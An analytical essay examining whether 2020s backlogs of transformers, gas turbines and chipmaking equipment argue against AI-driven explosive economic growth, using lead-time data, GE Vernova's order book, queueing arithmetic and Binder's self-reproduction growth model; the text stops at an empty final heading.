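# Do the equipment backlogs of the 2020s count against explosive economic growth?

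## The equipment shortages and the two ways of reading them

In the 2020s, demand for several kinds of heavy industrial equipment exceeded what the world's factories delivered. Buyers of power transformers, gas turbines, high-voltage switchgear and the most advanced chipmaking machines now face long waits, in some cases three or four years. The lead time (the time from order to delivery) for a large transformer in the United States has more than doubled since 2021. Manufacturers have large backlogs of firm orders they have not yet delivered.

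Both sides cite these shortages in a debate about how fast the world economy could grow. Some economists and AI researchers think that AI able to do most human work could raise growth about tenfold, to 30% a year or more. Industry would then have to expand several-fold within a few years, with many more power plants, data centres and chip factories. Sceptics argue that if transformer makers cannot keep up with an economy growing by about 3% a year, they will hardly keep up with one growing by 30%. Others answer that factories sized for flat demand always lag behind a sudden surge, so the backlogs reflect how badly the makers misjudged demand rather than how fast they could expand.

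### What the equipment does

A power transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. Long transmission lines run at hundreds of thousands of volts because a higher voltage carries the same power with less current and so loses less power as heat. Generator step-up transformers at power plants raise the voltage for transmission. Substation transformers lower it near the customers, and small distribution transformers, on poles or ground-level concrete pads, lower it again to what homes and businesses use. Power plants and large data centres both need transformers to connect to the grid.

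A gas turbine compresses air, burns natural gas in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades, which turn a generator. Gas-fired power stations use these turbines, and some data-centre developers now buy them to make electricity on their own sites. High-voltage switchgear is the set of circuit breakers and disconnecting switches that connects a power plant or a large customer to the grid and cuts it off when something fails. A short circuit that no breaker interrupts can wreck a transformer, so grid operators do not energise a site without this protection.

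An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, using light with a wavelength short enough to print the smallest features of current chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker. Chipmakers design their production process for the most advanced chips, including AI processors, around these machines, and factories for those chips cannot open without them.

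One missing piece of equipment can idle an entire facility. In *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, Bazilian and Baker describe two new data centres in Silicon Valley that were complete but could not operate because the equipment to supply them with electricity was unavailable.

### Lead times in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by its analysts Chopra and Boucher, puts the average wait for a transformer at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, with large units taking between 80 and 210 weeks. In the consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025, power transformers averaged 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Generator step-up units took 144 weeks according to *Transformers in 2026*, an article in the American trade magazine POWER, and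 143 according to Wood Mackenzie's own summary, *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske. Switchgear averaged 44 weeks, though waits may be longer at the highest voltages than this single figure suggests.

By then the wait for large transformers had stopped lengthening, at least for a quarter, and the average for power transformers had fallen by 10 weeks. That average was still far above its old level, and EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* (2025) notes that waits for both large types had stayed above 100 weeks since 2023.

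Figures for delivery times in 2026 are less precise and vary widely. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites analysts at the accounting firm PwC, who in May put delivery times for high-capacity units at up to four years. *Solving the Gridlock*, from the American energy research group RMI, gives the same maximum. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the consultancy McKinsey reported on 12 November that delivery times for generators and transformers worldwide had more than doubled since 2019 and exceeded three years in some cases.

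These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because Rystad's are minimums, PwC's and RMI's are maximums, and Wood Mackenzie's are averages. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) sorts transformers by type and not by voltage, so its averages cover very different machines. A buyer who orders a large transformer in late 2026 should probably expect to wait two to three years, or four if unlucky.

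How much waiting times have grown depends on the starting point. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, reports a roughly fourfold rise, from about six months to more than two years. Wood Mackenzie's figures rise from 50 weeks to 128, or about two and a half times.

Few companies make gas turbines or EUV machines, so their individual order books take the place of a survey. GE Vernova, one of the three big turbine makers, has orders booked years ahead.

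The shortage is also uneven. Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand for power transformers but only 10% short for distribution transformers. POWER reports that the smaller units have become easier to get, but this is true of only some types. According to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, waits for pole-top transformers eased while those for pad-mounted ones climbed to about 75 weeks. In the second quarter of 2025, waits were still growing for pad-mounted units, cable and reclosers (breakers that automatically restore a local line after a brief fault). The pole-top queue shrank because utilities had stockpiled in 2022 and 2023 and then needed fewer units, so the shorter wait is not evidence that factories sped up.

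Some people in the trade deny that there is a shortage. Patrick Tarver, who owns the transformer broker Bolt Electrical, told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class in 12 to 14 months, and that utilities wait longer because their approved-vendor lists exclude other suppliers. Tarver has a commercial interest in saying this, and his estimate leaves out the time before the buyer approves the engineering drawings. Still, it is close to Rystad's figure for ordinary units. If he is even partly right, purchasing rules cause some of the wait, and more factories would not remove that part.

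### Two studies of the years to 2030

*Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*, a June 2026 report by the American research institute RAND, examines the electrical equipment that AI data centres depend on. It lists 220 components, 113 of them for plants and lines connected to the grid and 107 for the customer's own site. The researchers scored critical components for vulnerability, using measures such as supplier concentration, trade volatility and signs of falling imports. In RAND's scenarios, where disruptions delay selected components, the United States has roughly 7 to 31% less net generating capacity available by 2030 than in a base case without additional delays. Disruptions to on-site batteries reduce effective capacity by about 8%.

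Generation equipment, including gas turbines, generally ranked as more vulnerable than transmission equipment such as large transformers. Data centres that generate their own power off the grid need many of the same components, so they still face the bottleneck.

The 31% is an estimate of the loss that interruptions could cause on top of existing waits, in scenarios that RAND calls illustrative. It does not cover how fast turbine or transformer factories could expand without interruptions, so it is not a limit on growth. The trade statistics behind the ranking are also rough. For geothermal wells, which rank among the most vulnerable components, the researchers had to use the customs code for drilling platforms.

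A study from Johns Hopkins University comes closer to the question of pace. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, estimated how much equipment American buyers will need each year to 2030 and how much of it they could get. The need has two parts, new capacity and the replacement of old units that fail:

$$TC(y) = C(y) + \sum_{k=1}^{y-1} TC(k)\,\Delta F(y-k)$$

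Here *TC(y)* is the total capacity to install in year *y*, *C(y)* is the part that serves new power plants and new loads, and *ΔF(a)* is the share of units that fail in their *a*-th year. Yao and Dvorkin converted the total capacity into the materials needed to build it. An ordinary transformer, for example, takes 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (GVA), a unit of electrical capacity close to a gigawatt. They used international production and trade tables to estimate how much of each material reaches the makers of such equipment. They then used a model to divide the materials among the types of equipment, giving priority to the grid's bulk transformers, and counted any unmet need as the shortage.

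In their baseline case, the need roughly doubles from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 in 2027, and reaches 754 in 2030. Supply falls 7% short in 2027 and 16% short in 2030. If electricity demand grows faster, the 2030 shortfall is 28.5%.

In the study's preprint, the 2027 shortages are in converters for wind turbines, chargers for electric vehicles and the equipment inside data centres, where about half the need for dedicated transformers and 65% of the need for backup power units goes unmet. Bulk transformers fall short only in 2030 and only in the high-growth case, by 14.5%. That shortfall grows to 25% if a trade disruption cuts off materials, and *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports this higher figure. The shortfall would drop to 5% if utilities could run existing transformers harder whenever conditions allow. Press coverage in November 2026, after the study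 had appeared in *Cell Reports Sustainability*, gave the impression that transformers in general would run short from 2027.

Yao and Dvorkin point out that the late date for bulk transformers is partly an artefact of their model, which gives those transformers priority over everything else. The study therefore gives no reason to think that transformers are safe from shortage until 2030, or that their shortage starts in 2027.

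In the model's baseline case, deliveries grow from 238 GVA in 2025 to about 633 GVA in 2030, or 22% a year, with an 84% jump between 2026 and 2027 alone. No manufacturer has promised growth like this. The model allows it because it sets no limit on factories, workers or test bays, so the real shortages could be worse than the model projects.

The shortages could also be milder than the model projects, since it leaves out prices, substitution and learning. Copper is the first material to run out in the model, yet Yao and Dvorkin estimate that this equipment uses only about 9,000 tons of it a year, while the world refines more than 20 million. Transformer makers could surely get a few thousand tons more by bidding higher. If copper does hold them back, the more likely obstacle is a limited supply of winding wire made to the right specification, which Boucher and colleagues mention.

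### Explosive growth, and what each view claims

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They use the earlier peak so that a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. An economy growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. At 30% growth, the economy would almost double while a buyer waited 128 weeks for a transformer.

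The case that AI could bring such growth starts from the fact that people are hard to multiply and machines are not. If AI can substitute for workers, then an economy can build more labour by investing, just as it builds more capital. In one of the models that Erdil and Besiroglu examine, growth exceeds 30% a year when

$$\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where *c̄* is the cost of an AI system that does the work of one person and *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate *c̄* at about $15,000 from the price of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. A savings rate of 20% is then enough.

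The calculation holds the price of hardware constant, which Erdil and Besiroglu regard as conservative. Holding it constant assumes that firms can buy ever more chips, and the power to run them, without bidding up the price. The backlogs bear on this assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they list bottlenecks in energy and capital among the reasons for doubt.

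On the *transient view*, the backlogs are a short-run adjustment and are weak evidence of how fast industry could grow. Makers have been slow to expand because they feared being left with idle plants, and they would build much faster if they trusted the demand. Some evidence supports this account of their motives. Chopra and Boucher write that a transformer maker can take decades to break even on an investment, and that firms with full order books and high margins have little reason to take the risk. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* describes turbine makers who remember the collapse of orders before the pandemic and doubt that the current boom will last. The transient view would be false if output still rose only slowly when makers had several years of firm orders, good margins and every reason to trust the demand.

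On the *ceiling view*, the backlogs reflect a lasting limit on how fast supply chains can expand, well below the pace that explosive growth requires. Its supporters can point to shortages at several levels of the supply chain. The Indian generator maker Powerica cannot get enough engines, Mint reports, so more assembly halls would not help it. Siemens Energy is converting a gas-turbine plant to make large transformers, which uses capacity that could have eased the turbine shortage. The ceiling view would be false if output of the scarce equipment grew by 30% or more a year for several years running, or if buyers learned to do without it.

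Shorter queues alone would not settle which reading is right. Wood Mackenzie expects the American shortage of generator step-up transformers to narrow from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030. This forecast only partly supports the transient view, because Boucher and colleagues attribute the improvement both to new factories and to weaker government support for renewable energy, which means fewer orders. Supply growing 10% a year could also catch up with ordinary demand and still be far too slow for an economy that doubles every two and a half years.

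### Three questions that often run together

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One question is how fast industry can expand as it is now, with people doing the design, management and manual work. The backlogs are direct evidence on this question, though they come from a period when many equipment makers were not trying very hard to grow.

Even if people still did the physical work, AI might help industry expand faster by drawing up custom designs, planning factories, finding suppliers and handling purchasing and permits. Large transformers take a long time partly because buyers order them to their own specifications, and if Tarver is right about vendor lists, some of the delay is office work that AI might shorten. AI would do much less to ease the shortage of skilled labour that manufacturers also cite, because workers would still have to wind the coils.

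The third question concerns full automation, which assumes that AI and robots can do all the production work that people do. Factories could then produce labour as well as goods. Growth would be limited by the maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its net output in making more of itself. Queues caused by scarce skilled workers and cautious managers have little bearing on that rate. Queues for materials matter more, because a transformer plant run by robots would still need copper wire and electrical steel, and the mines and mills that supply them would have to grow just as fast.

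## What a lead time measures

The lead time for a transformer or a turbine is the queue wait plus the build delay. The queue wait is the time until a production slot opens, and the build delay is the time needed to design, make, test, ship and install the unit after that. An extra factory or a wave of cancellations shortens the queue wait, but neither speeds up build steps such as drying a coil. The build delay matters to an economy that grows by reinvesting its output even when there is no queue, but the lead times in the news are mostly queue wait.

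### How long the work itself takes

Engineers first design a large transformer to the buyer's specification and wait for the buyer to approve the drawings. The factory then buys copper wire, electrical steel and insulation. Workers wind the coils, stack the core from thin steel sheets and dry the assembly in an oven, because moisture ruins the insulation. They then seal it in a tank of oil and test it above its working voltage. A specialist haulier carries it to the site, where a crew installs it and tests it again.

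Lead times from before the shortage give a rough upper limit on how long all this work takes up to delivery, because buyers then spent little time in a queue. Trapnell put those lead times at about six months, and Wood Mackenzie put them at 50 weeks. If the work still takes 26 to 50 weeks, then queueing took up 78 to 102 of the 128 weeks that American buyers waited in 2025, or 60 to 80%.

This may slightly overstate the queue wait, because the build delay has probably grown too. When a transformer factory waits three months for winding wire, the buyer sees a longer build delay, but the cause is a queue at the wire maker. A supply chain with a queue at every level can therefore look like one with slow production.

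### Little's law

Order books also contain information about waiting times. In queueing theory, Little's law states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the average time each one spends there. For a manufacturer this gives

$$W = \frac{B}{Q}$$

where *B* is the backlog in gigawatts, *Q* is the output in gigawatts per year and *W* is the time in years from order to delivery. The law strictly applies to long-run averages in a steady system. When the backlog is growing, *B/Q* is still useful as the time the maker would need to deliver everything already on its books if output stayed constant. A new buyer at the back of the line would wait about that long.

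*B/Q* includes units already under construction, because these are undelivered too, although people often call it "the queue". Suppose a company delivers 20 GW of turbines a year and needs 18 months to build each one. It will have a backlog of 30 GW even if every buyer gets a production slot immediately.

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for the build delay of a gas turbine. GE Vernova ended 2025 with 40 GW of firm orders and planned to ship somewhere in the "high teens" of gigawatts in 2026, according to MarketBeat's (2026) transcript of the January earnings call. At that rate, a firm order takes a little over two years to ship. If the company starts work only once an order is firm, design and manufacture cannot take longer than that on average, and they may take much less. This limit excludes installation at the power plant, which takes additional time.

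### GE Vernova's order book

GE Vernova reports its firm backlog together with slot reservations, which are paid claims on future factory capacity that are not yet firm orders. In July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) announced that the total had grown from 100 to 116 GW in three months. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) gives the split as 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations. The company expected output to reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026 and planned 24 GW for 2028 and 30 GW for 2030.

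At a constant 20 GW a year, the company would take 5.8 years to deliver the 116 GW, finishing in the spring of 2032. If output instead expands as planned, rising evenly between the announced figures, the company delivers 10 GW in the second half of 2026, then 22, 24, 27 and 30 GW in the following four years. That makes 113 GW by the end of 2030, and the last 3 GW follow early in 2031. This fairly modest expansion shortens the wait by more than a year, to about 4.6 years.

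The delivery dates GE Vernova quoted to customers fit this calculation. In July 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

The result depends heavily on which output figure is used. GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace the same order book would last almost ten years. A yearly figure is the better guide because shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter, but the yearly figure of 20 GW was still a target in July.

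The October results put the total at 122 GW, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street* (2026), and the company now expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year. New business had nevertheless slowed. Scott Strazik, the chief executive, told investors on 28 October that both turbine orders and slot reservations had fallen off, as Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reported. Together with the figures for 2025 from GE Vernova (2025) and for the end of that year from GE Vernova, the series looks like this:

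| End of | Firm orders and reservations (GW) | Change over the quarter (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 | |
| September 2025 | 62 | +7 |
| December 2025 | 83 | +21 |
| March 2026 | 100 | +17 |
| June 2026 | 116 | +16 |
| September 2026 | 122 | +6 |

If GE Vernova shipped 5 GW in the third quarter, as its target implied, it signed about 11 GW of new contracts, down from 20 GW the quarter before. The new contracts were still about twice what it shipped, so the wait grew. Delivering the 122 GW would take 6.1 years at 20 GW a year, and on the company's planned path it would finish around the middle of 2031.

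Strazik gave the newest outlook in a talk at a Goldman Sachs event after those results. According to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary of the talk, he expects 15 to 20 GW of new contracts in the fourth quarter, up from an earlier forecast of at least 13 GW. By the end of 2027 he expects at least 150 GW under contract, at least 90 GW of it firm, and he said that the company would then in effect be sold out through 2032. Planned output for 2028 to 2030 totals 81 GW, which leaves 69 GW for 2031 and 2032, or about 35 GW a year. So Strazik seems to assume that output will keep rising a little after 2030, and he did say that he was not capping it at 30 GW a year.

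### Why a long wait is compatible with fast growth

How the ratio of backlog to output changes over time depends on how fast orders come in and how fast output grows. Suppose that new orders arrive at *k* times current output, and that output grows at a rate *g*. The backlog *B* grows by whatever the maker does not deliver:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = (k-1)\,Q$$

Output in the denominator is growing as well, which pulls the ratio *R = B/Q* down. The two effects together give

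$$\frac{dR}{dt} = (k-1) - gR$$

The ratio stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so it settles at

$$R^{*} = \frac{k-1}{g}$$

If an industry's output grows 10% a year and its orders run 20% above output, its ratio of backlog to output settles at 0.2/0.1, or two years. If output grows 50% a year and orders run at double output, the ratio settles at 1/0.5, also two years. (The rates compound continuously, so a *g* of 0.5 means growth of about 65% over a full year.) The two order books would look equally bad relative to output, although one industry is growing five times as fast as the other.

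A new buyer in a growing industry waits for less time than the ratio suggests, because the factories speed up while the buyer is in the queue. Once the ratio has settled, the wait is

$$T = \frac{\ln k}{g}$$

which is the time that output needs to grow to the present rate of orders. It comes to 1.8 years in the slow industry and 1.4 years in the fast one. An industry growing at 30% a year, the pace of explosive growth, would still keep its customers waiting about a year and a half if orders ran 50% above output. The existence of a queue therefore cannot count against explosive growth, since an explosively growing economy would probably have plenty of them.

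The ratio is an even weaker guide to growth when a surge in demand is only a few years old. It starts near zero and at first rises about *k* − 1 each year, almost regardless of *g*. If orders are double output for two years, the ratio reaches 1.8 years when output grows at 10% a year and 1.3 years when it grows at 50%. A small error in estimating orders would hide that difference.

GE Vernova's plan to raise annual output from 20 to 30 GW by 2030 amounts to growth of about 10% a year. Its outlook for 2027 implies signing orders for about 1.7 times as much as it ships. If both figures held, the ratio of backlog to annual output would settle at seven years, not far above the present 6.1. If output grew at 35% a year instead, with orders still at 1.7 times output, the ratio would settle at two years.

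For a *given* excess of orders, then, a longer queue does mean slower growth. A supporter of the ceiling view could fairly reply that anyone who knows *k* can work out *g*. But measuring *k* requires output figures, and anyone who has several years of those can calculate growth directly, without the queue.

The model also treats *k*, the ratio of new orders to shipments, as fixed, but it cannot stay fixed for long. GE Vernova is on course to sign around 70 GW in 2026 while shipping less than 20, which puts *k* between 3.5 and 4. If *k* stayed at 3.5 and output grew 10% a year, the backlog would eventually reach 25 years of output, but buyers would give up or find substitutes long before that.

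### What inflates an order book

Not all of the capacity in the order book will necessarily be installed. Slot reservations are the largest uncertain part. They rose from 29 GW in September 2025 to 63 GW in June 2026, while firm orders rose from 33 to 53 GW, so reservations accounted for almost two thirds of the order book's growth in that period.

The wait depends heavily on how many reservations become firm orders. On the planned path, GE Vernova would deliver the firm orders it held in June 2026 by about November 2028. If half the reservations also became firm, it would finish around the start of 2030, and if all of them did, early in 2031. More than two years of the apparent queue therefore depend on customers who have not yet placed a firm order.

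Some evidence suggests that the reservations are serious. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that customers converted 10 GW of them into firm orders in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the remaining 63 GW would become firm in about a year and a half. Strazik forecasts 90 GW in firm orders by the end of 2027, assuming that conversions continue on roughly this scale. But this is his own forecast, and the conversions so far may have come from the customers who were surest of their projects. A slump in data-centre construction would be a better test of how serious the remaining reservations are.

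Advance payments give some protection against cancellation. In the talk that MarketBeat summarises, Strazik discussed a contract with SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, for slightly less than 8 GW at one site in Ohio. GE Vernova had already collected more than half the contract value and expected to make most shipments in 2028 and 2029, so SoftBank would lose a lot by cancelling. But 8 GW is nearly five months of output at 20 GW a year, so one customer's plans can noticeably lengthen or shorten the wait for others.

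Duplicate orders are harder to measure. A developer who fears missing out can reserve turbines for the same power plant from two makers and later cancel one of the reservations. Until then, both makers count the project. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in August 2026 and Mitsubishi had 35 GW for its large turbines, according to the energy writer Jaffe (2026). Adding GE Vernova's 116 GW gives 220 GW, but some power plants may be counted twice in that total. Each maker knows only its own contracts, and there seems to be no good public estimate of the overlap. The cost of a reservation discourages duplicates, but a second deposit may be worth paying when a delay of several years could ruin a project.

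Buyers who order early inflate the order book even if every order is genuine. Imagine utilities that need the same number of transformers every year and order each one as far ahead as the lead time requires. If the lead time rises from two years to three during 2026, then over that year they have to order everything they need for 2028 and for 2029. Orders double, although nobody needs more transformers. More generally, with a steady need of *N* units a year, the rate of orders is

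$$\text{orders} = N\left(1 + \frac{dT}{dt}\right)$$

where *T* is the lead time. American transformer lead times rose by 70 weeks between 2021 and 2024, on Wood Mackenzie's figures. Over those three years, buyers who planned ahead in this way would have ordered about 45% more than they needed. Many buyers surely did not plan so neatly, so this is an upper estimate of the effect. It also leaves out stockpiling, as with the pole-top transformers.

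Early orders lengthen the queue, which makes buyers order even earlier. Turbine buyers also reserve early to secure today's price, because prices have been rising. Strazik said that new gas contracts cost 10 to 20% more, on a comparable basis, than at the end of 2025.

Once lead times stop rising, orders drop back to *N* even if the need is unchanged. The slowdown that GE Vernova reported in October is therefore weak evidence that customers want fewer turbines. Strazik attributed the unevenness partly to how far ahead customers are willing to commit. The rush of orders in the preceding year was likewise weak evidence of how many more turbines customers wanted.

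### What the order books do establish

A backlog is the running total of orders minus deliveries and cancellations, so it can only grow if orders exceed deliveries. GE Vernova's combined total grew in each of the five quarters to September 2026. The total increase was 67 GW, which is more than three years of production at 20 GW a year. Firm orders grew by 20 GW in nine months, so optimistic reservations cannot explain all of the increase. Jaffe reports that Siemens Energy booked 15 GW in a single quarter and that the big makers' backlogs were all rising, so GE Vernova did not simply take customers from its rivals.

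The company underestimated demand. In January 2026 it expected to have about 100 GW under contract by the end of the year, assuming it signed a little over 30 GW during the year. It reached 100 GW by the end of March, and is likely to sign about twice as much over the year as it had assumed. Factories planned to meet the January forecast would have fallen behind orders however quickly the company could build them.

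Forecasting errors explain why a queue appears, but they explain less well why the plan for clearing it is so gradual. In July 2026, after its order book had more than doubled in a year, GE Vernova was planning to increase output by only about 10% a year. The company has plenty of money. It ended September with $16.8 billion in cash, and in October its board doubled the share buyback programme to $20 billion, as Zonebourse reports. Strazik said he saw no need for additional capital to meet current demand. A manufacturer that could expand faster but feared being left with idle plants would behave this way, but so might one whose suppliers could not provide more castings and forgings.

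## How much delay a fast-growing economy can bear

A build delay slows growth because the steel and machinery in a half-finished factory produce nothing until it opens. How much growth is lost depends on how fast the economy could grow if everything it built went into service immediately. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that growth rate from American industrial statistics in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes full automation and no other change in today's techniques.

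### Binder's calculation

Binder started with the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 398 industries buys from every other. The entry for steel, for example, gives the dollars of ore, coal and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of steel. Binder then added statistics on the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

He then added two industries to replace the workers. One makes robots that each cost $30,000 and do the work of about four full-time employees because they hardly ever stop. The other runs data centres, where a server and its share of the building cost $425,000 and replace about 130 people.

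If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, and nobody consumes anything, total output has to satisfy

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

*x* lists each industry's output. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, such as the ore used to make steel. *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment. *B* lists the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output, so *gBx* is the new capital that lets every industry expand at the rate *g*. The fastest steady growth rate that satisfies the equation is the maximum self-reproduction rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

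Binder ran the calculation for several patterns of working hours. His central case assumes that plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance and cooling. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.79 a year raises output by 120% over a year, and explosive growth of 30% a year corresponds to a rate of 0.26.

| What the calculation includes | Rate at today's operating hours | Rate near full time | Doubling time near full time (years) |
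|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Plus build delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The delays in the fourth row average one month for equipment and six months for structures. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save, which Binder offers only as an illustration. At today's operating hours, the model gives growth of about 26% a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth, so reaching the threshold requires either longer hours or a lot of saving.

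These rates are so far above the present 3% mainly because an automated economy could reinvest most of its output. The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment only replaces worn-out capital. More factories would be of little use without more workers to staff them. At the maximum growth rate, machinery would also rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%.

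The rate is more sensitive to the cost of machine labour than Binder sometimes suggests. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. By his own figures, that increase cuts the rate by about two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46, though the economy would still grow by 58% a year.

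Energy matters about as much. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the energy, at the costs projected for 2030, the rate would be 0.45 before counting any build delays. Binder estimates that such an economy would use 1.42 times as much electricity, and it would presumably need more transformers and switchgear to carry it.

The result also holds outside the United States. With coarser data, free labour and present operating hours, the rate is 0.54 for the United States and averages 0.54 across 16 rich countries. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39.

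### What delay does to the growth rate

A toy economy with one good shows what delay does. Suppose the good is a machine that makes more machines, and that $100 worth of machines yields $80 worth of new ones a year, after replacing those that wear out. If each takes *T* years to build, the machines that enter service today came from the output of *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = 0.8\,K(t-T)$$

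where *K* is the stock of working machines. If the stock grows steadily at a rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of *e^(gT)* when work on today's machines began. The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

$$g\,e^{gT} = 0.8$$

With no delay, *g* is 0.8. As *T* rises, *g* falls, but less than proportionally, because a slower-growing economy loses less by waiting. The table also covers the case where the economy reinvests only half its net output, which replaces 0.8 in the formula with 0.4.

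| Build delay *T* (years) | *g*, all reinvested | Doubling time (years) | *g*, half reinvested | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 0.19 | 3.7 |

If the toy economy reinvests all its output, it can grow 30% a year with an average build delay of up to about 4.2 years. If it reinvests only half, the limit falls to 1.6 years. The 4.2-year figure is an upper bound because people will consume some of the output, and how much they consume matters as much as how long they take to build.

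One good is a drastic simplification of 398 industries, but the formula tracks the full calculation closely. With a half-year delay on everything, Binder gets 0.58, where the formula gives 0.59. With two years for structures and half a year for equipment, which average 1.25 years because the two make up about equal parts of the capital, he gets 0.46 and the formula gives 0.45. (The 0.59 in his final results is a different case, with shorter delays and costlier mining.)

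*T* is also shorter than the time from groundbreaking to opening. Builders commit materials gradually until just before the factory opens, so the average material sits unused for about half the construction time. Binder's estimate of six months for structures therefore corresponds to building a factory in about a year. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months.

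Time spent waiting in a queue should not count toward *T*. While a buyer waits for a production slot, the factory is making transformers for other customers, and the steel for the buyer's unit is still available for other uses. A three-year queue therefore does not reduce the factory's output. Large transformers took 26 to 50 weeks to deliver before the shortage, which is a better guide to *T* than the 128 weeks buyers waited in 2025.

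A wait in the queue becomes a build delay when a missing part holds up everything around it. The two finished data centres in Silicon Valley that stood without power, for example, had buildings and other equipment that were producing nothing. A developer who knew the delivery date could have started later and invested the money elsewhere in the meantime. So a long queue slows growth mostly when developers don't expect it to be so long, or when they build anyway, hoping to get power early.

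Even if we mistakenly count all 128 weeks as build delay and apply that delay to everything the economy makes, the formula gives growth of 41% a year with full reinvestment, but only about 26% if half the output is reinvested. Today's lead times are not enough by themselves to rule out explosive growth in a fully automated economy.

A long build delay for a single kind of equipment costs much less, provided that its makers can plan ahead. Suppose that items worth 1% of all capital take four years to build and everything else takes half a year. The one-good formula then becomes

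$$g\,(0.99\,e^{0.5g} + 0.01\,e^{4g}) = 0.8$$

and *g* falls only from 0.59 to 0.57. But in four years at that rate the economy grows almost tenfold. The makers of the slow item have to start now on the units that an economy ten times as large will need, so they have to be far bigger than present demand would justify. Hardly any manufacturer has ever planned this way, and GE Vernova, which misjudged its orders for a single year by a factor of two, would have found it very hard.

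### The years before full speed

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too few machine builders and metalworks. In a separate calculation with 71 broader industries, Binder estimated how long it would take to reach the right mix. In the calculation, a planner decides at each moment which industries to expand, limited by existing capacity and by growing industries' demand for one another's output. People always consume at least as much as they do now.

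Machinery and metal production expand first and double within months, because they start out small relative to what fast growth requires. Electricity grows the slowest of the critical industries. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less room to expand it by redirecting resources, and power plants require a lot of capital. Without build delays, and with plants running near full time, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years. With an average delay of half a year and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. If the economy saves only 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

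Even in the model behind the fastest forecasts, electricity takes 4.3 years to double at first, which is growth of about 17% a year. Growth becomes explosive, passing 30% a year, only during the second doubling.

The makers of power equipment would have to speed up much sooner than that. Suppose that generating capacity now grows 3% a year and that another 3% wears out. Factories then deliver equipment equal to 6% of capacity each year. For capacity to grow 17% a year, they would have to deliver 20%, more than three times as much, and reach that rate near the start.

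In the transition Binder describes, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The machine tools needed to make more robots are scarce, and the prices of physical goods rise for a while. Idle or underused factories increase production, and more people may work in them than before.

The fast-growth model therefore predicts a shortage of capital goods at the start. The ceiling view predicts shortages too, so their existence doesn't count for or against the model. The two views differ on what happens next to the output of machinery makers, which in the model rises sharply within months. Binder counts those months from full automation. If equipment makers expand before then, as some are doing for data centres, the economy will begin the transition with a better mix of industries and finish it sooner.

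### Two earlier assessments

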